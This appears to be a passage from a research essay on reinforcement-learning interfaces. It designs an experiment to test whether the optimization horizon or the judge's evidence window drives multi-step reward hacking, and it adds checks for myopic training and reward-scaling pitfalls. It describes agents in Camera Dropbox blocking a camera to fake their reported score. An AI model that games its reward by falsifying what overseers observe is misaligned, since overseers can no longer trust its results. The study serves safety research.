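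MO-Gymnasium keeps the five values but makes the reward a list of numbers, one per objective. It includes a wrapper that turns the list back into a single reward by taking a weighted sum (Farama Foundation, *MO-Gymnasium is a standardized API and a suite of environments*). With the source's example weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, rewards of 1, −0.5 and 0 become 0.7.

Neither extension can score an earlier action, so neither makes a new reward timing possible. They do show that researchers will adopt a non-standard reward format if it suits their question. But with Safety-Gymnasium, the question came first, since the theory of constrained decision problems is older than the software.

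### A test of horizon against evidence window

Such an interface could test the claim that the optimization horizon, not the evidence window, drives multi-step reward hacking. The existing evidence, from Farquhar and colleagues, comes from two tasks. Longer horizons increased hacking in Camera Dropbox, while approval based on a simulated outcome brought hacking back at a one-step horizon in the task with rewritten applications. Because the tasks and judges differed, we can't tell which effect is larger.

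A direct test would vary both the evidence window and the horizon in Camera Dropbox, where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. The judge is a small fixed network that rates how much each move helped to deliver one box. Its input always includes the board before the move and the move itself. Depending on the evidence window, the input also includes no later evidence, evidence from the next four steps, or evidence from the rest of the episode. This later evidence comes from the camera and the score counter, and the agent can make both give false readings. The three horizons are one step, four steps and the full 50. Three windows, three horizons and five random seeds make 45 runs, or about 45 million steps if each run takes about a million, as in the original PPO experiments.

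Everything else stays fixed, and all ratings still arrive at the end of the episode, regardless of what the judge has seen. The true score comes from the full board. This score records how often the agent delivers exactly one box and how often it blocks the camera and delivers two.

The test is informative only if the judge forms an opinion from the evidence, as a person would, rather than calculating a rating from rewards and estimated prospects. Suppose four steps bring a total reward of 1, while the judge's estimate of the agent's future prospects falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With a four-step horizon and a judge who rates each step immediately, each rating is the change in prospects, and the first action's credit is the total reward plus the sum of the ratings, or 1 + (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.7. With a one-step horizon and a judge who waits four steps, then adds the rewards and the change in prospects,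 the credit is also 0.7. For such a judge, the horizon and the window describe the same calculation.

The researchers should decide how to read the results before running anything:

| Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Hacking rises with the horizon in every window and differs little between windows | Supports it |
| Hacking rises with the window even at a one-step horizon | Refutes it |
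| The window matters only at longer horizons | Supports a weaker claim, that hacking needs a long horizon but the window affects how much occurs |
| No agent hacks, even with a 50-step horizon and the longest window | No evidence, because the agents may never have discovered the hack |
| Agents rarely deliver any box | No evidence, because they failed at the task |

"Rises" could mean a rise of at least 30 percentage points, and "differs little" a difference of less than 10. Five seeds per setting can establish only large differences between two settings. Suppose each run ends up hacking either almost always or almost never. If five of the ten runs hack, the probability that all five are in one particular setting by chance is 1 in 252. If only three hack, the probability is 1 in 12, so a result of three against none would need more seeds.

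The application task suggests that hacking will rise with the window at a one-step horizon, which would refute the claim as worded. A follow-up could show the judge the actual board afterwards instead of the camera and counter. This needs 30 more runs, because the on-sight condition stays the same. If hacking fell, the harm would come from evidence the agent can influence rather than from waiting itself. That would fit the shopping experiments, in which hindsight made assistants more honest.

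### Checking that the myopic runs are myopic

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a one-step horizon, so the researchers should test the training program directly. They can take a stored episode, add 100 to the score of action 5 and run the credit rule again. If the horizon is one step, the signal for action 2 should not change. A program that gives a whole attempt one shared score will fail this test, and so will one that normalizes scores across a batch, because a single large score shifts the average for every action. Batch normalization doesn't necessarily make the horizon longer, so the researchers should switch it off for this check and examine it separately.

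The judge needs the same test. If the researchers change the log entries that follow action 2 and ask for a new on-sight rating of action 2, the rating should stay the same. If it changes, the judge is receiving information about later events.

Reward scaling is easier to overlook. The `NormalizeReward` wrapper in Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers* divides rewards by the standard deviation of the discounted return, which it computes with its own γ (0.99 by default). Suppose one move brings an immediate reward of 1 and no approval, and another brings no reward and an approval of 0.7. A myopic learner should prefer the first. If the wrapper divides the reward by 5 and the trainer adds the approval afterwards, the comparison becomes 0.2 against 0.7, and the learner prefers the second. A statistic about long-run returns has changed the choice even though the horizon is still one step.

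These checks miss any selection that happens outside the learner. To detect such selection, the researchers can run the complete training process, including any procedure that discards weaker versions, on the game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. A myopic process should produce agents that defect.

### Objections

Returning a number is simpler than managing records. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* claims that Gymnasium users can switch at "near zero migration cost", but that switch adds only one number, the cost, which is a much smaller change than adopting records. Even one extra number has produced competing conventions. MetaDrive puts the cost in `info` and keeps the usual five values, according to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, while PowerZooJax offers a wrapper for each format. A record system should therefore behave like Gym by default,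 with one final score per action, so that only people who study timing need the other fields.

Training could also become slower, either because computation takes longer or because the agent needs more experience. Extra signals need not slow computation much. *MO-Playground* (2026) runs environments with several rewards on graphics processors, and attributes the limited speed of earlier toolkits to their use of ordinary processors. Records that arrive irregularly would be harder to process in bulk than a fixed-length list. Agents that see fewer of their rewards also need more experience to learn. In the small grids, an agent that always saw its rewards learned up to twice as fast as one that had to predict the missing ones. This slowdown comes from the missing information, and an interface that filled the gaps with zeros would only hide it.

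Late scores create a more serious problem, because they concern actions chosen by old weights. Suppose the reply to a 200-token email arrives the next day, when the new weights make each of the email's tokens 2% more likely. Importance sampling on the whole email would multiply its influence by 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. Training libraries usually correct each token separately, which avoids such extreme factors but is less exact. Another option is to train the judge on the late records. This prediction method solved all three grids, but it is the kind of outcome-based approval that Farquhar and colleagues rule out. A developer with slow feedback may have to choose between stale samples and a judge trained on outcomes. The problem did not arise in the 45 runs because simulated episodes finish quickly.

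Results might become harder to compare if every laboratory wrote its own credit rule. *MOMAland* (2024), which introduced multi-agent benchmarks, warns that even minor differences in how researchers specify an environment can greatly affect an algorithm's performance, and credits Gymnasium's standard interface and versioned environments with reducing the problem. Credit rules would need version numbers too. A separate true score would let researchers compare agents trained under different rules on the same measure. OpenEnv instead encourages using one rubric as both the training reward and the evaluation metric, which Hugging Face presents as an advantage. This is convenient, but an agent that exploits a flaw in the rubric would then improve on both.

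A final objection is that a programmer could do much of this with a wrapper, which is largely right for a single experiment. The tests of MONA needed no new environment interface, although they did need changes to the training program, which a wrapper can't make. Wrappers also depend on details unrelated to the experiment. According to the Farama Foundation, the version of `NormalizeReward` for parallel environments restarts its running total at the end of an episode in one automatic-reset mode, and only on reset when automatic resets are off. In next-step mode, reward wrappers pass the placeholder reward from a reset step through unchanged. A shared record format would be most useful to the second laboratory that wanted to run the test, because that laboratory could replace the judge without first working out how the original wrapper handled resets.
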